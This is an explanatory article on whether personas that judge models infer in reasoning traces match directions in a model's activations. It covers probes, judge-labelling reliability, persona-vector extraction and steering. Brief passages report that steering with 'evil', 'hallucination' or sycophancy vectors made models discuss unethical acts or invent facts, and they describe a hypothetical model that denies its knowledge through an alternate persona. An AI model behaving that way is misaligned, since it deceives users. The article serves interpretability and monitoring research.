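# Do the personas inferred from a model's reasoning trace correspond to distinct directions in its activations?

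## What would it mean for a persona in a reasoning trace to have its own direction?

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long working text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give an answer. Parts of a trace can read like several people arguing over a problem. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) used a second language model, a judge model, to divide traces into "perspectives", each with a personality and a field of expertise. An inferred persona is a voice of this kind that a reader or a judge model attributes to stretches of the text. Other researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and have found directions in them that can be used to track and control character traits such as sycophancy. Experiments can test whether the personas match such directions, but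 the question must first be made more precise.

Take an invented example. A model has to decide whether a price that falls by 20% and then rises by 20% ends where it began. It writes:

> The fall and the rise are the same size, so they cancel. The price ends where it started, and the answer is yes. Wait, no. The rise applies to the lower price. Starting from 100, the price drops to 80 and then climbs to 96, so it ends 4% lower.

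Most readers will hear a quick proposer and a pickier character who objects. Real traces have passages like this. In one from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that Kim and colleagues studied, a draft of a rewritten sentence is followed by the objection "But that adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original". The judge model attributed the objection to a "semantic fidelity checker" low in agreeableness and high in neuroticism.

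The model's activations must differ between the two paragraphs about the price, if only because the words differ. A change of persona is one possible explanation for the difference, but the second paragraph also comes later, opens with "Wait", contains more numerals, checks rather than proposes, and sounds less trusting.

### Activations, directions and projections

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the list and adds it to the list. This running list is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Averaging the activations over all the tokens in a segment (a stretch of the trace with one label, often a paragraph) gives one list per segment. Each of the two paragraphs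 above then becomes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

A direction is an arrow in that space. The projection of an activation *a* onto a direction *v* is a single number for how far *a* lies along *v*:

projection = (*a* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖

Here *a* · *v* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) computes this number at every token of a trace, which gives a curve over time for each direction.

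Suppose activations have only two dimensions and the direction for scepticism is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the proposing paragraph has the activation (5, 0), its projection is 15/5 = 3. If the objecting paragraph has (2, 6), its projection is (6 + 24)/5 = 6, so it lies further along the sceptical direction. But doubling the proposing paragraph's activation to (10, 0) also gives a projection of 6. A projection measures only how far an activation extends along one direction, so a high projection for scepticism can come from something other than scepticism.

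The linear representation hypothesis is the reason to look for directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple formal version, in which each concept has its own vector and an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) puts the hypothesis in terms of measurement, saying that the projection onto a concept's direction should rise or fall steadily with the presence of the concept. Many concepts share one activation, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes activations as lying at different distances along thousands of directions at once. The objecting paragraph could score high on arithmetic, prices, negation and scepticism at the same time.

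The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every concept a network uses has a linear direction, is false. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak form, that some concepts have linear directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the hypothesis doesn't cover the concept that failed. The survey therefore calls for every such claim to specify a model, a layer, a defined concept and a dataset.

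One case in their survey involves a small model trained on moves of the board game Othello. The model has a linear map of the board, but experimenters missed it at first because they used the wrong labels. Their probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a label from activations, told black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the experimenters changed the labels to "my disc" and "your disc", accuracy rose to 99%. A judge model's "sceptical chemist" could likewise be a human description of something that the reasoning model encodes in other terms. In that case, a failed probe would be evidence against the label but little evidence about whether the trace has persona structure.

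### Six claims behind one phrase

"The personas are real inside the model" can stand for at least six claims. Each can hold without the next.

1. *Readers agree on the voices.* Two judges split a trace at the same places and describe the speakers in similar terms. This is a fact about the text, and it may have no counterpart in the activations. A judge with the whole trace in hand may call the first price paragraph overconfident because the second one refutes it, whereas the activations in the first paragraph depend only on the text up to that point.

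2. *A probe can read a segment's label from its activations.* A probe that detects the word "Wait" might do this quite well.

3. *A probe can still read the label when wording, topic and position give nothing away.* What it reads may not be the trait in the label, though. The judge wrote "disagreeable", and the probe may have found a signal that two results conflict.

4. *The directions that separate the segments are the trait directions that the labels name.* A direction for disagreeableness, obtained from other material, would have to separate the objector from the proposer. It could do so for one trace about prices and fail on the next problem.

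5. *The same persona returns to the same direction later in the trace and on other problems.* Even a direction this stable could be a by-product of the computation, in the way that a speedometer tracks a car's speed and moving the needle does nothing to the car.

6. *Changing the direction changes the voice and the reasoning.* The test here is steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes.

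Lee and colleagues distinguish decoding from steering in general terms. A probe can show that a representation has formed, but it takes an intervention to show that later computation uses it. The six claims do not form a strict hierarchy, however, and successful steering does not establish the other five. For example, steering a model along a direction for surprise might fill its reasoning trace with "Oh, wait" and even improve the answer when there is no persona for readers to agree on.

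Stability needs testing because what a direction represents can change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 model that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed a scripted conversation about the model's own consciousness. Afterwards, answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they had been, but answers about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, swapped sides, with the factual ones now projecting towards the non-factual end. Steering along a direction could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The team tested a small set of conversations, several of them chosen for strange role-play, so the results are not a reason to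 expect every direction to flip. Still, if a "factual" direction can invert within a few turns, researchers need to test whether a "sceptical" direction keeps its meaning over a long trace.

### What counts as distinct

The most direct way to measure whether two personas are distinct is to train a probe on labelled segments from some problems and test its accuracy on segments from other problems. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Using separate problems for testing matters because segments from the same trace share a subject and vocabulary, which a probe can use to predict the label.

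The angle between two personas' directions shows how closely they align. Its cosine is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Herrmann and colleagues computed directions for eight reasoning personas, such as a planner, a solver and a verifier, in four models, and defined the distance between each pair as one minus the absolute cosine. The average distance ranged from 0.45 to 0.73 across the models. The solver and the verifier were close, at 0.25, while the planner and the interpreter, which restates the problem, were nearly at right angles, at 0.82.

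Pairwise angles can hide the fact that a whole set of directions lies in a thin slice of the space, so the same team also reports an effective rank, which estimates the number of independent dimensions. The calculation finds the perpendicular axes along which the set of directions spreads, works out the share *p* of the total squared spread that falls on each axis, and takes

effective rank = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … )

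This measure equals 8 when eight axes have equal shares, and about 1.2 when two axes have shares of 90% and 10%. For the eight reasoning personas, it ranged from 1.85 to 3.74, depending on the model. Herrmann and colleagues note that these values may be low partly because they built all eight directions from the same prompt template.

Personas can still be distinguishable when the rank is low. Eight points spaced around a circle occupy only two dimensions, and a straight line can separate any one of them from the other seven, though with less margin for noise.

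The directions do not have to be orthogonal either. Suppose the average activation is (6, 8) for a critic's segments and (0, 10) for a planner's. The angle between them is about 37 degrees, so they are closer together than the solver and the verifier. A probe that computes three times the first number minus the second gives 10 for the critic's average and −10 for the planner's, and it will sort new segments almost perfectly as long as they do not scatter far from their averages. We would also expect personas to overlap, because any direction for carefulness will contribute to both a careful solver and a careful verifier.

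Finding that two directions are nearly perpendicular also doesn't prove much. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, which puts them within about a degree of perpendicular. Lee and colleagues note that this weakened earlier claims that treated near-orthogonality as a sign of meaningful structure. If the proposer's and the objector's directions were almost orthogonal, we would need to compare them with random directions before treating that as evidence that the personas are distinct.

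### Three pictures of the voices

If segments do turn out to be separable, at least three accounts could explain why.

On one account, the model simulates several speakers. The objector in the price example would then be a character with a set of traits, and if it returned a thousand tokens later, all of those traits would return with it. Models can do something like this with actual dialogue. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma a script in which two copies of a language model argue over whether they are conscious, and the projections of factual and non-factual answers swung back and forth as the model took each side. Unlike a reasoning trace, though, that script labeled each speaker's turns.

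Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the summary in *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. This supports the idea that models distinguish between speakers, but it also complicates the search for persona directions. If the model used a single "current speaker" representation for both the proposer and the objector, with different contents for each, neither persona would have its own direction.

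A simpler account is that the trace has one writer who switches between activities, as a person solving a mathematics problem reads, plans, calculates and checks. Herrmann and colleagues took their eight personas from a scheme of this kind, the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld's 1985 division of problem solving into episodes. On this view, the objecting paragraph has its own region of activation space because it is a check, and any other check would fall in the same region, whatever its tone. Segments that combine one persona's voice with another's activity could distinguish the two accounts. When the grumpy critic stops criticising and draws up a plan, the segment's activations should keep something of the critic if the model is simulating speakers, but should look like those of any other plan if it is only changing activities.

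The most sceptical account is that the trace has a conversational style and nothing persona-like behind it. In human writing, "wait" and "but" often precede a correction, so training that rewards right answers could favour those words. Kim and colleagues argue that the conversational structure is more than style. Conversational behaviour was more frequent on harder problems, and amplifying an internal feature for expressions of surprise doubled accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle. This is good evidence that the conversational wording, or something closely tied to it, helps the model reach right answers. It is weaker evidence for speakers, since a "wait" that prompts the model to recheck a sum would help just as much without a speaker behind it.

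*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theoretical reason to take the simulated speakers seriously. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, when it learns to predict human text. For example, continuing a story about two rival colleagues requires some model of what each of them wants. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which users talk to. As evidence, the three Anthropic researchers cite trait directions that control the Assistant's behaviour, and an "Assistant Axis" in activation space that already exists before the later training, when it seems to represent helpful human characters. A model could plausibly reuse this ability to simulate characters whenever its own trace starts to read like a discussion.

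However, this account does not extend easily to personas in a trace. It concerns a single dominant character, and its simplest prediction might be one Assistant talking to itself. It does allow for switching between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, the model might answer as Bob whenever the subject comes up, so that no character lies. But this thought experiment is about answers, and they say it is unclear whether models treat chains of thought as the Assistant's thinking or as an internal computation that helps produce the Assistant's behaviour. They are also unsure how complete their account is. They warn that the evidence may look too favourable because of a streetlight effect, since the representations that current methods can interpret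 may be disproportionately those carried over from pre-training.

Neither of the two teams that study personas in traces most directly claims to have found separate agents. Kim and colleagues attribute better reasoning to the simulation of "multi-agent-like interactions", but they write in their discussion that "our goal is not to take sides" on whether a trace is discourse among simulated groups or one computational mind's simulation of such discourse. Herrmann and colleagues coined the word "polylogue" for the set of projection curves over a trace, which they say "does not imply that the model instantiates discrete agents or voices". They also reject reading their personas as distinct identities or as signs of consciousness. Their personas are names for activities, so a direction for "verifier" could exist whether the trace has one speaker or several.

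## How are personas read off the text of a trace, and how reliable is the reading?

Researchers must mark which sentences of a trace belong to the critic before they can look for a critic in the model's activations. Kim and colleagues had a judge model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, do this labeling. The judge's mistakes carry over into any later comparison with activations, so its instructions and the checks on its work are important.

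### What the judge does

The judge receives a complete trace and first counts the perspectives in it. The prompt defines a perspective as a distinct "cognitive perspective or reasoning role". Its listed signs of one include personality and domain knowledge, but also words like "but", "wait" and "actually", corrections, moves from one subproblem to another, and shifts between roles such as calculation and verification. The judge must treat every identifiable shift as a boundary.

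Next, the judge fills in a personality questionnaire, the BFI-10, on behalf of each perspective. The questionnaire has two items for each of the "Big Five" traits, answered on a scale from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"). A trait's score is the average of its two items, after reversing the score of any item that describes the opposite of the trait. Agreeableness, for instance, is scored from "is generally trusting" and, reversed, "tends to find fault with others". The judge also writes a short description of each perspective's expertise.

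Finally, the judge divides the trace into turns. For each turn, it copies the first ten words and gives the number of the turn's perspective. The same perspective can appear in many turns.

In a DeepSeek-R1 trace on a chemistry problem, the judge found five perspectives and gave them these scores:

| Perspective | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
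| Planner/Executor | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Associative Expert | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Visualizer/Builder | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Critical Verifier | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Pragmatist/Strategist | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

Kim and colleagues measure a trace's personality diversity separately for each trait, as the standard deviation of the scores *v*ᵢ across its *N* perspectives:

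personality diversity = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*v*ᵢ − *v̄*)² ]

The agreeableness scores in the chemistry trace are 4, 4, 3, 1 and 3, with a mean *v̄* of 3. The squared deviations add up to 6, so the diversity is √(6/5), or about 1.1. The Critical Verifier contributes 4 of the 6.

For expertise, they convert each description into an embedding *e*ᵢ, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then measure how far the embeddings point away from their average *ē*:

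expertise diversity = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (1 − cos(*e*ᵢ, *ē*)) ]

Both diversity measures are zero by definition when the judge identifies only one perspective in a trace, however distinctive that perspective is.

### What the judge found

Kim and colleagues ran six models on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following. They mainly compared each reasoning model with an instruction-tuned model from the same family, which was trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. The instruction-tuned models also wrote out their reasoning because the prompt required it.

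Longer traces have more room for any behaviour, so the team's regressions for conversational behaviour compare traces on the same problem and control for the logarithm of their length. With these controls, R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than V3 to pose and answer questions more than once in a trace, and 21.3 points more likely to shift perspective more than once. For conflict between perspectives, the behaviour most like an argument, the gap was only 1.2 points and not statistically significant. R1's traces contained more conflict on average (3.2 instances against 1.5), but much of the excess seems to be associated with their length. QwQ-32B showed a clear gap of 29.3 points on conflict as well.

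In their analysis of trait diversity, Kim and colleagues report controlling for the number of perspectives. The table gives the difference in diversity between each reasoning model and its related model.

| Trait | DeepSeek-R1 vs. DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B vs. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | +0.567 | +0.825 |
| Agreeableness | +0.297 | +0.490 |
| Openness | +0.110 | +0.268 |
| Extraversion | +0.103 | +0.253 |
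| Conscientiousness | −0.291 | −0.402 |

The reasoning models' voices differ more in how anxious and quarrelsome they sound, and less in how diligent they sound. Expertise diversity was also higher, by 0.179 for R1 and 0.250 for QwQ-32B. Kim and colleagues note that the personality pattern resembles findings that human teams tend to benefit from varied levels of extraversion and neuroticism but suffer from uneven conscientiousness.

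They also observed personas appearing during training. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model without instruction tuning, on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Correct answers made up 90% of the reward and correct formatting 10%; conversation was not rewarded. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 steps. In an example from step 40, the judge identified one methodical problem-solver. In an example from step 120, it identified two personas: a diligent calculator who tries one combination after another and an evaluator who comments on the failures.

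In their main text, Kim and colleagues describe an exploratory thinker high in openness and extraversion, and reflection "marked by Neuroticism", but the scores in their supplement are less extreme. Both personas score 2.0 for neuroticism, the same as the single voice at step 40, and their extraversion scores are 1.5 and 2.0. The two personas differ most clearly in what they do. Every one of the calculator's turns contains equations, while the evaluator's turns are remarks such as "We are still not finding a solution."

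### The test on human debates

Kim and colleagues checked the judge on texts whose real speakers they knew. They took 1,196 conversations from the Intelligence Squared debates, with two to eight participants each, removed the speaker labels and ran each conversation together into one block of text. The rank correlation between the judge's estimate and the true number was 0.86 for speakers and 0.89 for turns. These are good results, but a rank correlation only measures ordering, so a judge that always reported twice the true number of speakers would still score a perfect 1.

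Scoring the attribution of individual tokens is harder, because the judge's "Perspective 1" could be any of the speakers. Kim and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs perspectives with speakers, one to one, so that as many tokens as possible agree. Suppose Ann speaks 60 words and Bob 40. The judge assigns 50 of Ann's words and 10 of Bob's to Perspective 1, and the rest to Perspective 2. Pairing Perspective 1 with Ann gives 50 + 30 = 80 correctly attributed words, and the opposite pairing gives 20. The algorithm picks the better pairing, so the score is 80%.

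By this measure the judge attributed 82% of tokens correctly with two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. A labeller that assigned the whole text to one speaker would score 60% on Ann and Bob without detecting anything, because the algorithm pairs its only label with whoever talks most. Such a labeller always scores at least 50% with two speakers, 33% with three and 25% with four, and it scores higher when one speaker dominates the debate. The judge clearly beats those minimums. Kim and colleagues compare it with a random baseline, but the most talkative speaker's share of the text would have been a harder baseline to beat.

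The overall figure of 73% is an average of the judge's accuracies on debates, weighted by how often the judge found each number of perspectives in the models' reasoning traces. It doesn't measure accuracy on the traces themselves, because nobody knows the true speakers in a trace, or whether there are any.

For expertise, the team compared the diversity of the judge's descriptions with the diversity of the participants' real biographies and found a correlation of 0.55. This suggests that the judge picks up something about the participants' backgrounds, but the ranking by judged diversity accounts for only roughly 30% of the variation in the ranking by real diversity (0.55² ≈ 0.30).

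### Where the debate test runs out

Every debate had at least two speakers, so the test shows that the judge can find real speakers but doesn't show whether it wrongly finds several speakers in a monologue. The prompt lists saying "wait", correcting mistakes and switching between calculating and checking as signs of a new perspective, but one person solving a hard problem aloud will also do all of these.

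The judge doesn't simply assign a separate voice to each activity in a trace. It identified about three perspectives per trace on average for the reasoning models and fewer than one and a half for the others. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, the judge attributed generating phrasings, evaluating them and picking one to a single agent. It identified seven perspectives in R1's trace for the same task.

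This reply is partly convincing, but V3's trace is an easy case. It is one short paragraph that describes the model's choices after the fact ("I considered synonyms"), with none of the false starts that fill R1's version. A harder test would use a long, hesitant monologue by one known speaker. Such recordings exist. According to *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025), Alan Schoenfeld based his theory of problem-solving episodes on hundreds of hours of taped sessions in which students thought aloud. A judge that identified only one speaker in each of those transcripts would deserve much more trust.

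Kim and colleagues also had suitable material of their own for testing the judge. For another experiment, they generated 3,600 Countdown dialogues between two, three or four thinkers, each with a written persona and labelled turns. They kept 600 dialogues that reached correct solutions and generated single-voice solutions to the same problems. With the labels removed, the dialogues could test how well the judge identifies known speakers in the same kind of arithmetic it reads in traces, and the single-voice solutions could show how often it finds speakers who aren't there.

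The team did check the judge's counts of conversational behaviours on real traces. These agreed closely with counts by another model, GPT-5.2, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement with a human rater ranged from 0.63 for questions and answers to 0.86 for conflicts. But raters can agree on how often a trace contains "No, actually…" and still disagree about which persona is speaking.

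The personality scores are the weakest part of the protocol. The debate corpus includes biographies but no personality tests, so there was nothing to compare the scores with. The scores also risk being circular, because checking someone's work means finding fault with it, and "tends to find fault with others" is half of the agreeableness score. The Critical Verifier could only get its agreeableness score of 1.0, the lowest possible, if the judge strongly agreed with that item. The Visualizer/Builder got the maximum score for neuroticism, and the judge described it as "struggling with complexity". The reasoning models' voices varied most on neuroticism and agreeableness. We would expect this if the models simulate varied characters, but also if the questionnaire counts checking and hesitation as personality traits.

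### What wrong labels do to a comparison with activations

Suppose that a trace really has two personas, a critic and a proposer, and that they take up equal amounts of text. Along some direction, the critic's segments have an average projection of 6 and the proposer's an average of 4, so the true difference is 2. If the judge labels 73% of segments correctly and its mistakes are random, the averages that a researcher would measure are:

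labelled "critic": 0.73 × 6 + 0.27 × 4 = 5.46

labelled "proposer": 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × 6 = 4.54

The measured difference is 0.92, or 46% of the true one. Detecting it with the same confidence takes almost five times as many segments, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference (1/0.46² ≈ 4.7). A perfect probe would also score only 73% when graded against the judge's labels, because it would disagree with the judge whenever the judge was wrong. A probe that is right 90% of the time would score 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27, or about 68%.

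Using 73% for two personas is somewhat pessimistic, since the judge managed 82% on debates with two speakers. More generally, if *k* personas have equal shares of the text, the judge labels a fraction *a* correctly and its mistakes fall evenly on the other personas, the surviving fraction of a true difference is (*ka* − 1)/(*k* − 1). The debate results then give:

| Speakers | Tokens attributed correctly | Minimum score for a single label | Surviving fraction of a true difference |
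|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 76% | 33% | 0.64 |
| 4 | 69% | 25% | 0.59 |

These figures may still overstate how well the judge identifies the voices in a trace, because debaters are different people with their own vocabularies and opinions, while the voices in a trace all come from one model. So a weak or missing match between personas and activations could result from errors in the labels.

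Random labeling mistakes can only hide a difference between personas, but systematic ones can create a spurious difference. If the judge tends to start a new persona at "But", its labels will correlate with that word, and a probe can score well by detecting it.

Some errors are clerical. In R1's sentence-rewriting trace, two turns open with the same ten words, "Alternatively, we can use: 'I threw my hatred into the". The published annotation starts the later turn at the earlier occurrence, so it also assigns to that turn sentences that the judge had attributed to four other perspectives. Averaging activations over the turn would mix five personas.

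### Is a critical verifier a persona or a task?

Other researchers label traces by activity rather than character. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* adapts Schoenfeld's scheme and gives each sentence one of seven labels: read, analyse, plan, implement, explore, verify or monitor. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) automates this kind of sentence labelling and applies it to traces from many models. The eight reasoning personas of Herrmann and colleagues also describe activities.

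Activity labels are easier to check, because a reader can usually tell whether a sentence restates the problem or tests a result. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) describes a procedure that avoids two weaknesses of the persona protocol. A fixed rule, rather than the judge, splits the trace at blank lines and after sentence-ending punctuation or semicolons. The judge, Claude Opus 5, then picks one activity for each piece and is instructed not to rely on "lexical shortcuts". In a pilot with 200 manually reviewed pieces, agreement was 83% with a minimal prompt and 90% with a more explicit one. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 73% for speakers, since the tasks differ, but they show that a prompt's wording can change agreement by several percentage points.

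Activities also vary a lot within a trace, and this variation can be described without referring to character. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) classifies reasoning steps by thinking skill, using a scheme from education research. Evaluation made up 18.8% of the steps in reasoning traces but only 5.4% in the final written solutions. A reader who infers a sceptical persona from the trace but not from the answer might be responding to this difference.

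The judge's description of the Critical Verifier reads like a list of tasks: re-evaluating assumptions, performing calculations to check for consistency, and identifying errors. Planner/Executor and Pragmatist/Strategist are also names for roles. To count as a persona in a stronger sense, the verifier would need traits that persist when it does other tasks.

In the published annotation of the chemistry trace, the Critical Verifier has fifteen turns, but not all of them are checks. One begins "But it's combined with two equivalents of the other diene" and only restates the problem. When the judge separately counted instances of verification, it found one in only one of the fifteen turns, although its narrow definition required an explicit comparison with the target solution. So the label doesn't simply mean "verifying". The judge may have identified a sceptical character who stays sceptical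 while restating the question, or it may have relied on the word "But", which opens eight of the fifteen turns and no turn by any other persona. Both explanations fit these turns about equally well.

To find segments that combine one persona's voice with another's activity, such as a plan in the verifier's voice, researchers would have to label voice and activity independently and set segment boundaries by a fixed rule. If too few such segments exist because each persona nearly always performs its own activity, a direction that separates the personas will also separate the activities, and researchers can't tell from the probe's accuracy, however high, which of the two it detects.

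## How are trait and persona directions found in activations?

To check whether a trace's critic lies along a direction for disagreeableness, researchers first need to find that direction using material other than the trace. The most widely copied method is from a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises. A persona vector is a model's average activation when its responses show a trait, minus its average activation when they don't. Chen's team computed these vectors in two small chat models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), but also studied politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

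### From a description to a vector

The pipeline needs only a trait's name and a short description. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used it to build vectors for both poles of each Big Five trait. The steps are:

1. A strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other for its opposite. For "consistent", the low pole of openness, one prompt asks for established methods and the other for novel ones.
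2. The same model writes forty questions that give the trait room to appear without naming it, such as how to organise the workflow of a team project. Half are for building the vector and half for testing it.
3. The chat model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt.
4. A judge model scores each response for the trait from 0 to 100, and researchers discard responses that didn't do what their prompt asked.
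5. For each remaining response, the researchers average the residual-stream activations over all the response's tokens.
6. They average these within each group and subtract one group's mean from the other's.

Suppose the trait is scepticism and activations have two dimensions. One sceptical response has three tokens with activations (3, 4), (4, 6) and (5, 8), which average to (4, 6). A second sceptical response averages (6, 6). In a third, which averages (8, 0), the model ignored the instruction, so the judge gave it 10 out of 100 and it drops out. The sceptical mean is then (5, 6). Two trusting responses average (1, 3) and (3, 1), for a mean of (2, 2). The persona vector is

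(5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4)

If the third response had been kept, the vector would have been (4, 2), which points about 27 degrees away from the filtered vector. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) also discards incoherent responses and considers filtering essential for getting a meaningful direction.

The subtraction gives a different vector at every layer, so researchers have to choose which layer's vector to use. Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at five layers with equal coefficients and had a judge score the results. The average trait score was 57 at layer 15, 71 at layer 20 and 57 at layer 25. For carelessness, the scores were 16, 84 and 18. A researcher who tested only layer 15 might have concluded that the model has hardly any direction for carelessness.

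### Do the vectors work?

Steering adds a multiple α of the vector to each activation. With α = 1, adding the vector (3, 4) to the activation (5, 0) gives (8, 4) and raises its projection onto the vector from 3 to 8. If the vector represents the trait, the model's responses should show more of it. Anthropic reports that steering with the "evil" vector made the model talk about unethical acts, and steering with the "hallucination" vector made it invent facts.

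The trait scores below, from Feng and colleagues, show how much the effect varies. GPT-4.1-mini judged the responses, and on a sample of 200, its ratings correlated with those of three human experts at 0.91 on average.

| Vector | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = +1 | α = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
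| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The "dependable" vector can't add much because the model already scores 93.5 without it. The "self-interested" vector also has little effect, which the team attributes to safety training. A weak steering effect is therefore poor evidence that a trait has no direction.

The other main test is whether a trait direction predicts the model's behaviour. Chen's team wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured the projection onto the trait direction before the model began to respond. High projections preceded responses that showed the trait. This is useful for monitoring, but because the prompts asked for more or less of the trait, the projection may partly reflect the instruction rather than how the model will behave.

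In a harder test, the team trained a model on real conversations that projected strongly onto the sycophancy vector, and it became more sycophantic than a model trained on random conversations. Some of these conversations, such as requests for romantic role-play, had looked harmless to a judge model. So a direction can pick up something that a reader of the text misses, and when a judge and a projection disagree, the projection isn't necessarily wrong.

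The method's weak point is that subtraction keeps every difference between the two groups of responses. If the model writes shorter sentences when it's told to be impolite, the impoliteness vector will also contain some of the direction for short sentences.

### A space of roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, started from whole characters instead of traits. They listed 275 roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and hive, and tested the chat models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts, giving 1,200 responses. The questions included how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A judge sorted the responses into full role-play, partial role-play (where the model still calls itself an AI) and no role-play.

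A role vector is the average activation over the responses in one of the first two groups. A role such as pirate has no natural opposite, so there was no second set of prompts whose activations could be subtracted. The team subtracted the mean of all the role vectors instead. Since a role could yield both a "full" and a "partial" vector, each model had between 377 and 463 role vectors.

The team then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors spread most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they spread most, and so on. Four components accounted for 70% of the spread in Gemma, eight in Qwen and nineteen in Llama. Hundreds of characters therefore differ mostly in a small number of ways, at least for these roles and questions.

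The first component is nearly the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. When the models answered as themselves, their activations were almost at the evaluators' end of this component, but well inside the range on the other leading components. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings such as swarms and hives to individuals such as teenagers and procrastinators. In Gemma, it runs from informal roles to systematic ones. The third component differs even more between models. The team chose its labels for this component, such as "passionate to robotic" in Llama, by looking at which roles fell at each end, and added question marks to them.

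The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the mean of the fully role-played vectors. Its cosine similarity with the first component is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally identified itself as Qwen, but under steering it identified itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. This change suggests that the axis controls more than tone.

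Lu and colleagues also repeated the analysis with 240 traits, using the paired-prompt pipeline. The first component of this trait space runs from traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm to others such as flippant, mercurial and bitter.

A trait vector is meant to isolate one property. A role combines many traits with knowledge, vocabulary and favourite subjects, so it is closer to what a reader means by a persona but harder to interpret. For example, a passage that projects highly onto "pirate" may just be about ships. Role vectors are also measured from the average of all the roles in the list, so adding many similar roles would shift every vector.

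The personas that judge models identify in reasoning traces are mostly verifiers, planners and analysts. Roles of this kind cluster at the Assistant's end of the first component, so this component, which captures the main way characters differ, would do little to separate a verifier from an analyst. Any difference would have to appear on later components, which are harder to interpret and vary from model to model. It would also have to be distinguishable from the effects of subject matter. In ordinary chat responses, the components of role space accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations, and Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

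### Fitting a direction to trait scores

The methods so far treat a trait as present or absent. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used graded scores. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, among them Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger, and explain every answer in character. The answers provided trait scores, and the explanations served as a description of the character. The model then responded to ten everyday instructions in keeping with each description, while the researchers recorded its activations. For each trait at each layer they fitted a linear regression:

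score = *w* · *a* + *b*

Here *a* is the average activation for all characters with the same score, *b* is a constant, and the list of weights *w* is the trait's direction. This probe predicts a score instead of a category.

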